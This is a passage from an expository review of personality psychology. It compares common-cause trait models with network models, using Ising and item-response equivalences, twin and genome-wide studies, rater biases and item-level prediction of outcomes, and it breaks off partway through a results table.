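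Pairs of items also often remain correlated after the analyst accounts for their domain. Trait theorists usually explain such pairs by adding facets, which makes the model more complex. With 60 items and six domains, the simplest model needs 60 loadings and 15 correlations among domains. Adding 24 facets means 24 more loadings and unobserved variables each. A facet with only two items explains just one correlation that the domain couldn't, which is hardly better than stating the correlation.

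Networks are not obviously simpler, though. For the 24 facet scores, a model with six domains needs 39 numbers (24 loadings and 15 correlations), while the network of Costantini and colleagues uses 138. Advocates of networks can reply that we can observe direct links between behaviors and try to change them, which we can't do with latent traits.

### Why good fit cannot settle the question

The Ising model and certain latent variable models fit yes-or-no answers equally well, and a short derivation shows why. Physicists first used the Ising model for magnets, in which neighboring atoms tend to point the same way. *Three Representations of the Ising Model* (Kruis and Maris, 2016) and *An Introduction to Network Psychometrics* (Marsman, Borsboom and colleagues, 2018) connect the model to item response theory, the family of latent variable models behind many ability tests.

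Code each answer x as +1 for yes and −1 for no. In the Ising model, the probability of a whole pattern of answers is proportional to

exp(Σ τᵢxᵢ + Σ ωᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ),

where τᵢ is the tendency of item i to attract a yes, ωᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between items i and j, and the second sum runs over all pairs. A positive link makes matching answers more likely. There is no latent trait in this formula.

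Suppose each link is a product of two numbers, one for each item, so that ωᵢⱼ = aᵢaⱼ. Let s = Σ aᵢxᵢ be the weighted sum of a person's answers. Squaring s produces every product of two answers, so the sum over pairs equals ½s² minus a constant. For example, with three items and every a equal to 0.5, three matching answers give s = 1.5 and ½s² = 1.125, while the sum over pairs is 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. If one answer differs from the other two, ½s² is 0.125 and the sum over pairs is −0.25. The difference is 0.375 in both cases, and a constant difference doesn't affect the probabilities.

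The next step uses a standard fact about the bell curve. If θ is a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then the average of exp(sθ) is exactly exp(½s²). We can therefore replace exp(½s²) with an average over an invented variable θ. Since sθ is a sum with one term per item, exp(sθ) splits into separate factors, one for each item. The items are therefore locally independent once θ is fixed, and the probability of a yes is

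1 / (1 + exp(−2(τᵢ + aᵢθ))),

which is a standard model in item response theory, with θ as the latent trait and aᵢ in the role of a loading. In the example with three items (and every τ equal to zero), both models give a probability of about 0.24 to each of the two patterns in which all answers match, and about 0.09 to each of the other six.

Kruis and Maris add a third possibility, that the behaviors correlate because of who ends up in the sample. If a survey mostly reached people who were both talkative and cheerful, or neither, the two traits would correlate among respondents even if they were unrelated in the population.

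Few networks have links of exactly this product form, but the equivalence still holds for the others if we allow more latent variables. We can write any table of links as a sum of product tables, each of which adds one latent variable. A network of ten items may need as many as nine. In that case the equivalence gives the common-cause model little support, because nine traits behind ten items summarize almost nothing.

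Restricted versions of the two models do make different predictions. *Latent Variable Models and Networks*, a 2021 paper on what such equivalences mean, proposes comparing one common cause with a sparse network by checking how the correlations change when the analyst controls for the other items. If a single trait lies behind all the items, every partial correlation has the same sign as the ordinary correlation, is weaker than it, and is never exactly zero. Sparse networks can violate each of these conditions. Suppose going to parties and living near one's old school each bring a person more friends, but are unrelated to each other. If both correlate 0.5 with the number of friends, controlling for that number changes the correlation between them from 0 to −0.33, which a single common cause could not produce.

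The assumed distribution of the trait may also matter. Analysts often assume a bell curve across the population. In the latent version of the Ising model, θ follows a bell curve only among people who gave the same answers. Across everyone, strong links can give its distribution two humps. If every a is 0.5, this happens with ten items but not with three. An analyst could therefore tell a strongly linked network from a latent trait by assuming a single bell curve, but not if the trait could have any distribution.

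For personality questionnaires, these tests are mostly evidence against the idea that one cause explains everything, which few trait theorists believe. A model with five domains, facets, and secondary loadings can reproduce many of the patterns that a single trait cannot. Adding latent variables makes a model harder to reject with questionnaire data.

### Whether the edges replicate

An edge is useful only if it also appears in new samples. In a study the size of Costantini and colleagues', with 964 people and 24 facets, an estimated partial correlation will typically differ from the true one by about 0.03. The average negative edge in their network was about twice that size. An ordinary significance test would detect a true edge of 0.07 in about 57% of new samples of 964 people, and a true edge of 0.11 in about 92%. With 200 people, the figures would be about 15% and 31%. Centrality rankings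 add up many such estimates, so small differences in rank are unreliable.

Researchers have mostly used data on mental disorders to debate whether networks estimated from questionnaires replicate. Forbes, Wright and colleagues (2017), in *Evidence That Psychopathology Symptom Networks Have Limited Replicability*, compared networks of depression and anxiety symptoms from two national surveys of about 9,000 people each. They concluded that individual edges and centrality rankings replicated poorly. Borsboom, Fried and colleagues reanalyzed the surveys in *False Alarm?* (2017) and found that the two networks were very similar. The disagreement is partly about what should replicate, since two networks can have similar weights overall while many weak edges appear in only one of them. Networks from personality studies with a tenth as many people may not be as stable.

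Poor replication of particular edges counts against networks as a method, but it may also be a sign of a common cause. In the earlier example with ten items and a single trait, all 45 edges have a true value of 0.083. A study of 200 people would detect about nine of them on average, and a second such study would also detect about nine, but only about two would be the same. The two teams might publish quite different networks and different central items, even though the population hadn't changed and no item was more central than any other.

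Even if the edges replicated well, that wouldn't show that they are causal, because a latent trait that affects everyone in the same way would produce the same edges every time.

### Words, liking and habits of answering

Both explanations concern what people are like, but a questionnaire records what someone says about a person. Leising, Borgstede and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Judgments on Different Person-Descriptive Attributes Correlate With One Another?*, point out that two ratings can correlate without a common cause or a direct link between behaviors, because the words overlap in meaning, the rater likes or dislikes the person, or the rater tends to answer in a certain way. They think most correlations between ratings are some mixture of all of these.

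"Punctual" and "reliable" overlap in meaning, so a rater may base both judgments partly on how many minutes late a person usually arrives. Suppose lateness is scored so that less of it gets a higher score. If ratings of punctuality correlate 0.8 with that score, ratings of reliability correlate 0.5 with it, and nothing else links the two ratings, they will correlate 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. The common-cause model gives the same product, but here the correlation arises because the rater used one fact in both ratings, not because of a hidden trait.

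Even an experiment could give a misleading result because of this. If a friend persuaded someone to leave home ten minutes earlier, that person's ratings for both punctuality and reliability would rise. The person would have changed only one habit, but it would look as though a change in one trait had caused a change in the other, as the network model predicts.

Overlap in meaning especially weakens claims about central items because, as Leising and colleagues note, the most central item in a network may simply be the one whose meaning overlaps most with the others. Such overlap is common because test developers usually write several items to capture the same trait. In Costantini and colleagues' network, the strongest route by betweenness ran between sincerity and fairness. Being sincere may make people fairer, but it seems at least as likely that raters consider some of the same conduct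 when they judge both.

How much a rater likes someone affects ratings of many traits, because most words for describing people are also compliments or insults. Someone who likes Tina will tend to rate her as more joyful and less jealous, whatever she does. Psychologists call this the halo effect. When people rate themselves, self-esteem takes the place of liking. Leising and colleagues describe an experiment in which people watched videos of others doing a task. Some viewers were told that the people in the videos had rated them badly, and gave much harsher ratings in return.

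The halo effect is a serious rival to the idea that the general factor of personality reflects better-functioning personalities. A study that extracted the factor from self-reports in three samples might support that idea, because the factor correlated with life satisfaction and self-esteem. Pettersson and colleagues, in a 2012 study described by Leising and colleagues, separated what words mean from how flattering they are. They used 30 sets of four words, such as "assertive", "overbearing", "modest" and "submissive". The first two describe a high level of the same tendency and the last two a low level, but "assertive" and "modest" are the flattering ones. The general factor grouped words that were similarly flattering, even when their meanings were opposed. A high opinion of oneself explains this more easily than actual behavior does, because a person can hardly be both unusually assertive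 and unusually modest.

Wording items more neutrally also weakens the general factor. When Bäckström and Björklund did this, its share of the variation in total scores fell from 53% to 27%. According to *The Properties and Utility of Less Evaluative Personality Scales*, some questionnaires contain more socially desirable items than others, and the more desirable items are the most strongly related to the evaluative factor.

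Researchers can remove much of this bias by asking different people about each trait. Chang and colleagues combined 45 samples in which people had been rated by both themselves and acquaintances. Different traits correlated 0.16 on average when both ratings came from the same acquaintance. The correlation was 0.03 when one rating came from the person and the other from an acquaintance, and 0.04 when the ratings came from two different acquaintances. This suggests that about three-quarters of the 0.16 correlation came from the rater and not from the person being rated.

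That result weakens the argument for networks that rests on the correlation between agreeableness and conscientiousness. If most of that correlation reflects how much raters like someone, less of it is left for shared causes or direct links to explain. The result is much less relevant to items within one domain, such as liking parties and liking people, because their correlation may well also appear in a second person's ratings.

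Using several raters removes biases peculiar to one rater, but a halo effect can remain because some people are liked by nearly everyone. Overlap in meaning between traits also remains, because two acquaintances who have both waited for the same late friend may each count that lateness toward both traits. But raters disagree even about the same trait, which makes correlations across raters too low. If two raters' scores for each trait correlated 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.04 between different traits would imply a true correlation of 0.08.

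The third distortion, response style, is usually easier to deal with. Some people tend to agree with almost any statement. This raises the correlation between "I like parties" and "I like people", and also leads these people to agree with both "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". If a questionnaire includes opposite statements like these, analysts can detect the habit and correct for it.

Researchers could avoid all three distortions by recording behavior directly, for example with smartphones or in games played for money. To support the claim that two behaviors share a cause, they would have to show that the records of those behaviors correlate, that the correlation disappears after controlling for a third variable, and that the third variable changed first. Leising and colleagues know of no personality study that has done this.

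## Twin and genetic studies

A person's DNA sequence is set at conception, so no later habit can have caused it. This makes genes a better starting point than questionnaire answers for working out what causes what. If party-going and talkativeness go together only because of extraversion, as the common-cause model holds, then any genes or life experiences that contribute to their correlation must do so through extraversion. Researchers can test this prediction with twins, even without knowing which genes are involved.

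### Comparing identical and fraternal twins

Identical twins come from a single fertilized egg and share nearly all their DNA. Fraternal twins, like other siblings, share on average half of the genetic variants that differ between people. Both kinds of twins usually grow up together, so if identical twins are more alike than fraternal twins, genes are the likely reason.

Franić (2014), in *From Structural Equation Models to Next-Generation Sequencing*, gives the arithmetic. Divide the variation in a trait into three parts that add up to 1. A stands for genetic effects that simply add together, C for surroundings that make twins alike (such as their parents' income), and E for everything that makes them differ, including errors of measurement. Then

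identical-twin correlation = A + C,

fraternal-twin correlation = ½A + C,

so A is twice the difference between the two correlations. Johnson and Krueger (2004), in *Genetic and environmental structure of adjectives describing the domains*, analyzed a US survey in which twins rated how well the word "creative" described them. The ratings correlated 0.34 in identical pairs and 0.17 in fraternal pairs. That gives A = 0.34, C = 0 and E = 0.66.

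The same subtraction works for the correlation between two behaviors. Suppose liking parties correlates 0.48 with talking to strangers when both answers come from the same person. Researchers can also correlate one twin's liking for parties with the other twin's tendency to talk to strangers. If this cross-twin correlation is 0.24 in identical pairs and 0.12 in fraternal pairs, genes account for 2 × (0.24 − 0.12) = 0.24 of the original 0.48. This part is called the genetic covariance. The other 0.24, the environmental covariance, comes from influences that the twins do not share.

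The twin method assumes that parents and teachers do not treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that matter for personality. Johnson and Krueger point out that identical twins may choose more similar friends without violating this assumption, because their genes may influence the choice.

A bigger difficulty is that genetic effects do not always simply add together. In British data from *How genes influence personality* (Lewis and Bates, 2014), creativity scores correlated 0.51 in identical pairs and 0.14 in fraternal pairs. The formula gives A = 0.74, which is impossible if identical twins correlate only 0.51. One explanation is dominance, in which the effect of one copy of a gene depends on the other copy. Identical twins share all dominance effects, while fraternal twins share only a quarter of them. Twins may also exaggerate their differences when they describe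 themselves, which would have a similar effect if fraternal twins did it more. Researchers can't estimate both dominance and C from twin data alone, so they have to leave one out.

### Two routes from genes to behavior

Suppose liking parties loads 0.8 on extraversion, talking to strangers 0.6 and laughing easily 0.4, and that genes account for half of the variation in extraversion. In the common-pathway model, all the influences that the three items share reach them through extraversion. Each item's genetic loading is therefore its loading on extraversion times √0.5, or 0.57, 0.42 and 0.28 respectively. The environmental loadings are the same, because environmental influences account for the other half of the variation in extraversion.

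The items' genetic loadings have to be proportional to their environmental loadings, but they don't have to be equal. If genes accounted for 80% of the variation in extraversion, every item's genetic loading would be twice its environmental loading.

The independent-pathway model leaves out extraversion. Shared genes and shared experiences act on each item directly, so the genetic and environmental loadings can take any values. For example, the genetic loadings might be 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and the environmental loadings 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4. The genetic loading is then twice the environmental loading for liking parties, but half of it for laughing easily. A single trait could not produce this pattern, because it would pass on genetic and environmental influences in the same ratio to every item.

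(In both models "shared" means shared by the items. Experiences that affect all three items in one twin, but not in the other twin, count as E.)

We can detect the problem only from the cross-twin correlations, not from ordinary questionnaire data. Each correlation in the questionnaire data is the product of the two genetic loadings plus the product of the two environmental loadings. For parties and strangers this is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.39. The other two correlations are 0.24 and 0.28, and a single trait with loadings of 0.58, 0.67 and 0.42 reproduces all three.

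| Pair of items | Correlation within one person | Correlation across identical twins | Second divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties, strangers | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| Parties, laughing | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Strangers, laughing | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.29 |

Under the common-pathway model, all three numbers in the last column would equal the share of the variation in extraversion that is genetic. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt's test for treatments relies on the same proportionality.

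Both pathway models also allow each item to have genetic and environmental influences that affect only that item. So the finding that single items remain partly heritable after researchers control for the broader traits doesn't favor either model.

### What the twin studies found

The common-pathway model is the independent-pathway model with added constraints, so it can never fit the data more closely. Researchers test whether it fits worse by more than chance would produce, using a chi-square value for the difference in misfit. If the constraints are true, this value should average about 1 for each constraint.

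Franić applied this test to 7,900 Dutch twins, including 1,528 identical and 1,277 fraternal pairs. The twins had answered a 60-item questionnaire with 12 items for each of the five domains. Within a domain, the 12 ratios of genetic to environmental loadings must all be equal, which gives 11 constraints per domain and 55 for the whole questionnaire. The chi-square difference was 3,115, far above the value of about 55 expected if the constraints held.

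One could object that many items belong to more than one domain, so Franić repeated the test with 94 secondary loadings added. The common-pathway model still failed, with a difference of 4,034 for 149 constraints.

But the violation was modest by another standard. RMSEA, a widely used index of misfit relative to model complexity, counts as good below about 0.05. It was 0.029 for the common-pathway model with secondary loadings and 0.025 for the independent-pathway model. On a second index, where higher values are better, the models scored 0.80 and 0.86, both below the usual standard of 0.90. Franić gives more weight to the chi-square comparison because it tests the specific constraints on which the two models disagree. That seems right for deciding whether the domains transmit all the shared influences, but the violation may be too small to matter to someone who only needs a good approximation.

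Franić also split the correlations among the 60 items into a genetic and an environmental table and ran a separate factor analysis on each. Each analysis found five factors that closely resembled the usual five domains. The independent-pathway model would have allowed the two tables to differ, for example with three genetic factors and seven environmental ones. Franić treats the resemblance as some support for real traits and suggests that the traits may transmit most of the shared influences, with exceptions for a few items.

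Franić's data were all self-ratings, so the five environmental factors may partly reflect which words people think belong together. Johnson and Krueger describe a 2001 study by McCrae and colleagues that used ratings by other people to separate the non-genetic correlations into real effects of the environment and effects of how people make ratings. Only the rating effects showed the five domains. However, Briley and Tucker-Drob (2012), in *Broad Bandwidth or High Fidelity?*, cite a criticism that McCrae and colleagues used simple subtraction where a full statistical model would have been more precise.

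#### Results for separate domains

Franić tested all five domains together. Three smaller studies tested domains separately, which can show whether some are more unified than others.

| Study | Complete twin pairs | What the twins rated | Where the full common pathway held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franić | 2,805 | 60 items | Rejected for the five domains together |
| Briley and Tucker-Drob | 807 | 16 facets | Extraversion, openness |
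| Johnson and Krueger | 590 | 25 adjectives | Extraversion, neuroticism |
| Lewis and Bates | 948 | 24 facets | Extraversion, after a change to the model |

Briley and Tucker-Drob studied 490 identical and 317 fraternal twin pairs, most of them about 17 years old, who had taken a US scholarship exam. The common pathway model fit significantly worse for agreeableness, conscientiousness and neuroticism. The misfit was clearest for neuroticism, with a chi-square difference of 35.5 for six constraints. It seemed to come from many small departures, and no single facet was responsible.

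The estimates for agreeableness show roughly where proportionality failed. In the most detailed independent-pathway model, compassion had a shared genetic loading of 0.54 and a shared environmental loading of 0.10, compared with 0.43 and 0.75 for trustfulness. These estimates are imprecise, but if they are roughly correct, the genes and the experiences that shape agreeableness do not act through the same trait.

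Openness passed the test, but this is weak evidence that it is a unified trait. One of its three facets, adventurousness, had a loading of only 0.23, so the test mostly concerned the relation between the other two. Briley and Tucker-Drob advise caution for the same reason, and they stress that both models fit all five domains well overall.

Johnson and Krueger studied 315 identical and 275 fraternal twin pairs aged 25 to 74. They compared models mainly by BIC, which penalizes extra parameters heavily and so favors the simpler common pathway model when the fit is close. For neuroticism, the common pathway model's BIC was better by only about two points. Its chi-square was 77.9, against 67.3 for the independent pathway model. An ordinary significance test would probably reject the common pathway model on that difference, so the choice of criterion may explain why it was accepted for neuroticism.

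Openness failed much more clearly. "Creative" had a shared genetic loading of 0.61 and a shared environmental loading of 0.47, while the loadings for "intelligent" were zero and 0.59. People who call themselves creative often also call themselves intelligent, but shared genes contributed almost nothing to this overlap in these data.

Extraversion has fit the common pathway model most consistently, though not in every study. Johnson and Krueger measured it with only three adjectives ("outgoing", "lively" and "talkative"), and Briley and Tucker-Drob with three facets, so violations of the model had little chance to appear. A 2002 study by Jang and colleagues, which Johnson and Krueger summarize, used the facets of a much longer questionnaire in Canadian and German twins. In that study the model failed in all five domains, and each domain needed more than one shared genetic factor.

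#### Whether the test is fair to trait theory

Lewis and Bates argue that the full common-pathway model is stricter than McCrae and Costa's theory, which it is supposed to test. In that theory, experience mostly shapes habits and skills, so environmental influences could act on the facets directly, while genetic influences should pass through the trait.

Lewis and Bates tested this with 510 identical and 438 fraternal twin pairs from a British registry, mostly women, with an average age of 61. The twins had completed the six-domain questionnaire that includes honesty-humility. They compared the models by AIC, another score that balances fit against complexity. A mixed model, in which genetic effects passed through the trait but environmental effects did not have to, did best for honesty-humility, agreeableness and emotionality (the questionnaire's nearest equivalent of neuroticism). The independent-pathway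 model did best for conscientiousness. Extraversion and openness at first needed a model with no structure, until Lewis and Bates added a few links suggested by the data.

Lewis and Bates's objection to the standard test is reasonable, but freeing the environmental loadings makes the test much weaker. If genetic effects are purely additive, a single genetic factor produces the same loadings whether it acts through a trait or on each facet directly. The mixed model could fail only because Lewis and Bates also included dominance effects, which had to be proportional to the additive effects. It fit better than the independent-pathway model by about five points for honesty-humility and by less than two for the other two domains. The unmodified common-pathway model fit worse than the independent-pathway model in all six domains.

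Their main conclusion is that one shared genetic factor is enough for each domain. This makes a domain more than an arbitrary collection of facets, but it doesn't show that the genes act through a trait.

One study suggests that trait theorists can't always make the common-pathway model fit best by adding narrower traits. *Using Bifactor Twin Modeling to Assess the Genetic and Environmental Dimensionality* applied bifactor models, which have one general trait and several narrower ones, to symptoms of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder in adults. The independent-pathway versions consistently fit better than the common-pathway versions. These were symptoms of a disorder, not ordinary personality items, so the result may not hold for personality.

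### Why rejecting one model does not establish the other

When the common-pathway model fails, we can reject the claim that a single trait transmits all the shared influences on a set of behaviors. This doesn't show that the behaviors influence one another, because the independent-pathway model has no links between behaviors either. In that model, liking parties and talking to strangers go together because the same genes and experiences affect both.

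The common pathway model could also fail for other reasons. The questionnaire may treat two traits as one, as the results of Jang and colleagues suggest. Rating habits may add correlations that depend on how flattering the items are. Franić mentions that the model assumes linear relations and leaves out genetic dominance and shared family environment, and any of these simplifications could produce some misfit.

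Direct links can also produce what looks like a shared genetic cause. A genetic correlation is the correlation between the genetic influences on two traits, and we calculate it as

genetic covariance / √(A₁ × A₂),

where A₁ and A₂ are the genetic parts of the variation in each trait. Return to the network in which one extra unit of party-going adds 0.56 units of talkativeness. Suppose genes account for half of the variation in party-going and have no effect of their own on talkativeness. They still affect it by way of parties, and account for 0.56² × 0.5 = 0.157 of its variation. The genetic covariance is 0.56 × 0.5 = 0.28, and the genetic correlation is 0.28 / √(0.5 × 0.157) = 1. A twin study would find that exactly the same genes influence both behaviors, although not one of them acts on talkativeness directly.

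A network can pass the common-pathway test even when there is no underlying trait. The earlier network of party-going, talkativeness and cheerfulness produced correlations of 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42. Suppose each behavior has its own separate outside influences, half genetic and half environmental. The variation that spreads through the network is then also half genetic, and so is each of the three correlations. The common-pathway model fits perfectly, with genetic loadings of 0.57, 0.49 and 0.42 and the same environmental loadings.

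This works only if the genetic share is the same for every behavior. If, for example, genes account for 80% of the outside influences on party-going but 20% of those on talkativeness and cheerfulness, the genetic share is 80% for both correlations that involve party-going but only 58% for the correlation between talkativeness and cheerfulness. The common pathway model would not fit because these shares differ.

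Equal genetic shares are plausible for personality. In *Personality Genomics*, Schwaba, Nivard and colleagues (2025) report no consistent evidence that some personality traits are more heritable than others. Single items do seem to differ in heritability. In Johnson and Krueger's data, identical twins' correlations on individual adjectives ranged from 0.15 to 0.42. But some of that spread comes from noise in the answers, which makes an item look less heritable without changing the genetic share of its correlations with other items.

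Franić's results therefore fit a network of behaviors about as well as they fit imperfect traits. If behaviors influence one another and are similarly but not identically heritable, their genetic and environmental correlations should have nearly the same structure, but a test with a large sample should still reject exact proportionality.

### Evidence from measured genes

Twin studies infer genetic effects from family resemblance, while genome-wide association studies measure DNA directly. Researchers look at hundreds of thousands or more of the places where people commonly differ by a single letter of DNA, and test whether people with one version score higher on a trait than people with the other. Because they run so many tests, they treat a version as linked to the trait only if chance would produce such a strong association less than once in 20 million tests.

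Early genetic studies of personality found almost no variants linked to it, because each variant has a tiny effect. *Robust inference and correlates from genetic associations with personality* (2026) combined 46 groups of participants, with between 611,037 and 1.14 million people for each of the five personality domains. According to Nature Asia's *Genetic variants associated with human personality* (2026), the study found 1,260 variants, 824 of them new. Common variants together accounted for 7.4% to 10.6% of the variation in each domain.

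Twin studies usually attribute 30% to 60% of the variation in personality traits to genes. Schwaba and colleagues think that rare variants, non-additive genetic effects, and short, unreliable questionnaires explain much of the gap between these estimates and the lower ones based on measured DNA variants.

Associations between DNA and personality might also reflect where people live or how their parents raised them. To rule this out, researchers compare siblings. Each child inherits one of a parent's two versions of a variant at random, so comparing siblings resembles a randomized experiment. Schwaba and colleagues report that results within families closely match those from unrelated people. Genetic variants are therefore unusually well suited to the tests that psychologists would like to run with treatments.

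Most of these studies, however, use total scores for a domain, which can't show how a variant affects each behavior. A variant that raises each of 12 neuroticism items by 0.01 points adds 0.12 points to the total, and so does a variant that raises only one item by 0.12 points. Only the first could act entirely through a common cause of all 12 items. A list of 1,260 variants could contain any mixture of the two kinds.

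#### Single items and variants that bypass the trait

In 2018, Nagel and colleagues ran a separate genetic association study for each item of a 12-item neuroticism questionnaire. Genetic correlations between the items ranged from 0.38 to 0.91. The items formed two genetic clusters, one about depressed mood and one about worry. Of the 255 regions of DNA that the researchers linked to at least one item, 138 were specific to a single item.

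The low correlations do not rule out a single cause, because the common-pathway model allows each item to have its own genetic influences. Some of the 138 regions may also affect other items too weakly for a study of this size to detect. The two clusters are stronger evidence against a single cause, though a trait theorist could reply that depression and anxiety are already separate facets of neuroticism.

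Genomic structural equation modeling, which Grotzinger and colleagues introduced in 2019, fits factor models to genetic correlations from association studies, even if the studies have different participants. *Polygenic risk of social isolation behavior and its influence on psychopathology* applied it to 11 traits, including neuroticism, extraversion, loneliness and several mental disorders. A model with one genetic factor fit poorly, scoring 0.53 on an index where 1 is perfect, while a model with two factors scored 0.97. Few people would have expected one factor to be enough, because these traits are much more varied than the items of one domain.

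The method also applies the proportionality test to individual genetic variants. Suppose a genetic factor has loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 on three items, and a variant raises the factor by 0.02 units. The items should then rise by 0.016, 0.012 and 0.008. If the variant instead raises only the first item, it must affect that item without acting through the factor. The test compares a model in which the variant acts only on the factor with one in which it can act on each item separately.

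A variant that fails the test is compatible with both explanations, because a common-cause theorist can say that it acts on one item's residual. But the explanations imply different effects on the other items, just as they do when friends drag someone to parties. If a variant directly affects only party-going, talkativeness and cheerfulness should also change in the example network, but not under a common cause. In principle, the variant would be a cleaner test than pressure from friends, because it doesn't bring company or alcohol with it.

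Genetic variants that affect only one trait are hard to find. Schwaba and colleagues describe a study that identified 579 variants associated with rule-breaking and impulsive behavior, 93% of which were in regions of DNA that earlier studies had linked to other traits. A variant associated with both party-going and talkativeness might affect one through the other, or affect each through a separate process in the brain.

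Genes can also act through a person's surroundings. People with genetic variants associated with openness tended to have moved to more cosmopolitan neighborhoods by midlife, which may have made them more open. That increase would appear as a genetic effect in both association and twin studies, even if it partly depended on the museums and restaurants nearby.

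## Predictions from single questionnaire items

Personality scores are related to people's income, health, marriages and lifespan. If a domain such as extraversion itself causes these outcomes, it should make little difference which extraversion items a questionnaire includes. If the outcomes instead depend on particular habits, such as overeating, some items will predict them much better than others, and the domain score may hide this.

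### What single items measure

Researchers usually measure each nuance, the narrowest kind of trait, with a single item, but two items can reflect the same nuance. *The finer details* (Stewart, Mõttus and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a trust facet with four items. Three of them, finding fault with others, having a forgiving nature and being suspicious of people's intentions, probably reflect different nuances. The fourth, assuming the best about people, may just be the opposite of being suspicious.

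Test developers have traditionally treated anything that an item does not share with the rest of its scale as error. To check this, researchers predict a person's answer to an item from their facet and domain scores, calculated without that item. The difference between the actual and predicted answers is the item's residual. If residuals were only noise, a person's residual would be unrelated to their residual on a later occasion, to the residual from a friend's rating of them, and to their twin's residual.

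Residuals, the variation unique to each item, are stable over time. Different raters agree on them to some extent, and most are partly heritable. In *Leveraging a more nuanced view of personality*, Mõttus, Bates and colleagues analyzed a questionnaire with 240 items. After correction for unreliable answers, the median heritability was 0.42 for the items and 0.28 for their residuals. More than 75% of the items' stable variation was unique to single items.

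Nuances can also change with age differently from the traits they belong to. Mõttus's *Item-Level Analyses Should Become Standard* describes a depression facet on which older people scored slightly lower than younger people, although they were more likely to say that they blamed themselves when things went wrong and had a low opinion of themselves.

Single items often predict outcomes better than longer scales do, although some psychologists think they are too noisy to use. Noise can't explain this advantage, because it makes predictions worse. Estimates of the amount of noise also differ. Ones, Wiernik and colleagues (2016) estimated that random error makes up 66% of the variation in a typical item on which one person rates another's drive to achieve. Mõttus and colleagues cite a correlation of about 0.65 between answers to the same item one or two weeks apart, which implies only about half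 as much error. People may remember their first answers, so the true amount could be somewhat higher than this correlation suggests.

The common-cause model can accommodate nuances because its equation gives each item a residual. But if the residuals are related to an outcome and the trait is not, nuances are a problem for claims about the trait's effects.

### How an outcome should relate to the items

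Suppose extraversion correlates 0.30 with income, and liking parties loads 0.8 on extraversion, talking to strangers 0.6 and laughing easily 0.4. If the items are related to income only through extraversion, their residuals are unrelated to income, and each item's correlation with income is its loading times 0.30, which gives 0.24, 0.18 and 0.12. If talking to strangers instead correlated 0.35 with income and the other two items hardly at all, it would be misleading to say that extraversion raises people's income.

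In *Towards more rigorous personality trait-outcome research*, Mõttus (2016) argues that researchers should check for this pattern before interpreting a link between a trait and an outcome as causal. The pattern is necessary for a causal claim about the trait but doesn't establish one. For example, if a high income made people more extraverted, the three correlations would still be proportional to the loadings.

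Some well-known links between traits and outcomes depend on only a few questionnaire items. One study found that heavier people scored higher on impulsiveness, a facet of neuroticism, but only because two of the facet's items were about eating too much. In a study of frailty among Britons aged 60 to 90, the link with extraversion came entirely from the items "active" and "lively". Mõttus compares such cases to a series of crashes caused by faulty landing gear, which would not be a reason to redesign the whole aircraft. But assertiveness and orderliness were related to body weight across all of their items, and Mõttus thinks that many links, perhaps most, generalize in this way.

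Goldberg (2016) proposed a simple index of how well a link passes this test: the correlation between the items' loadings on a trait and their correlations with the outcome. The index equals 1 in the income example, but it would also equal 1 if the items correlated 0.34, 0.28 and 0.22 with income, which are not proportional to the loadings. Goldberg recommends including items from other domains. This partly solves the problem, because those items have loadings near zero and their correlations with the outcome should also be near zero. But if two domains both affect income, including items from the second will lower the index for the first.

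#### A scale that failed the formal test

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt applied their proportionality test to a five-item life satisfaction scale and deaths over the following four years in a large study of older Americans. In an earlier analysis of 12,998 participants, the most satisfied third had a 26% lower risk of dying than the least satisfied third, after adjustment for health, income and many other differences.

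When the five items were scored separately, high scorers on four of them had a 15% to 28% lower risk of dying than low scorers. For the fifth, "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing", the difference was only 2%.

The formal test compares the average answers of people who died with those of people who survived. If one latent trait accounts for the link between answers and survival, the differences should be proportional to the items' loadings. In data from 12,135 people, the chi-square value for departures from this pattern was 57, compared with about 4 expected by chance. Another version of the test does not require the loadings. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt applied it to four groups, formed by combining survival with earlier exercise habits. The value was 142, compared with about 8 expected.

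An unmeasured cause of death such as illness does not easily explain the failure, because if illness were related to the items only through life satisfaction, the differences would still be proportional to the loadings. But illness might affect some items directly, for example by worsening the conditions of people's lives without making them regret the past. The test therefore rejects a single trait as the whole explanation, but it does not show that any of the five answers affects survival.

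Ozer (2016) objected that researchers using such tests will always reject exact proportionality if their sample is large enough. That is a fair warning about the chi-square values, but the gap between the fifth item and the others seems large enough to matter. The result may not apply to the five personality domains, since life satisfaction is not one of them. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt also note that without the fifth item, the scale might pass the test for mortality but still fail it for other outcomes.

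### Predicting outcomes in new people

Researchers have also compared how well items, facets and domains predict many outcomes at once. A formula with 50 items has an unfair advantage over one with five domain scores because it can fit more chance patterns in the data. Researchers therefore estimate the formula in one part of the sample and measure its accuracy in the rest. Chance patterns in the first part are usually absent from the rest, so relying on them makes the predictions worse.

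They also use penalized regression. Ordinary regression chooses the weights that make the squared prediction errors as small as possible. Penalized regression minimizes

squared prediction errors + λ × size of the weights,

where a larger λ pulls the weights closer to zero. Ridge regression measures the size of the weights by the sum of their squares, and the LASSO by the sum of their absolute values. The LASSO sets many weights to exactly zero, but it may choose almost arbitrarily between two similar items, such as "I often feel blue" and "I seldom feel blue". Ridge regression tends to divide the weight between them. The studies below used the elastic net, which combines the two penalties. To choose λ, the computer divides the training sample into parts (often ten), fits the formula to all but one of them, and checks its predictions on the part it left out. It repeats this for each part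 and keeps the λ with the smallest errors.

Seeboth and Mõttus (2018), in *Successful explanations start with accurate descriptions*, used data on 8,719 British adults born in the same week of March 1958, who answered a 50-item questionnaire at about age 50. The 40 outcomes included education, income, body weight, drinking and voting, and most came from a survey about five years later. Seeboth and Mõttus trained each prediction formula on three-quarters of the sample, tested it on the remaining quarter, and repeated this with 100 random splits.

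The table compares their results with those of two similar studies. The percentages are the share of the variation in outcomes that each set of scores predicted in the test samples. They are averages across outcomes in the first two rows and medians in the third.

| Study | People | Outcomes | Items used | Domains | Facets | Single items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeboth and Mõttus | 8,719 | 40 | 50 | 4.2% | (not measured) | 5.5% |
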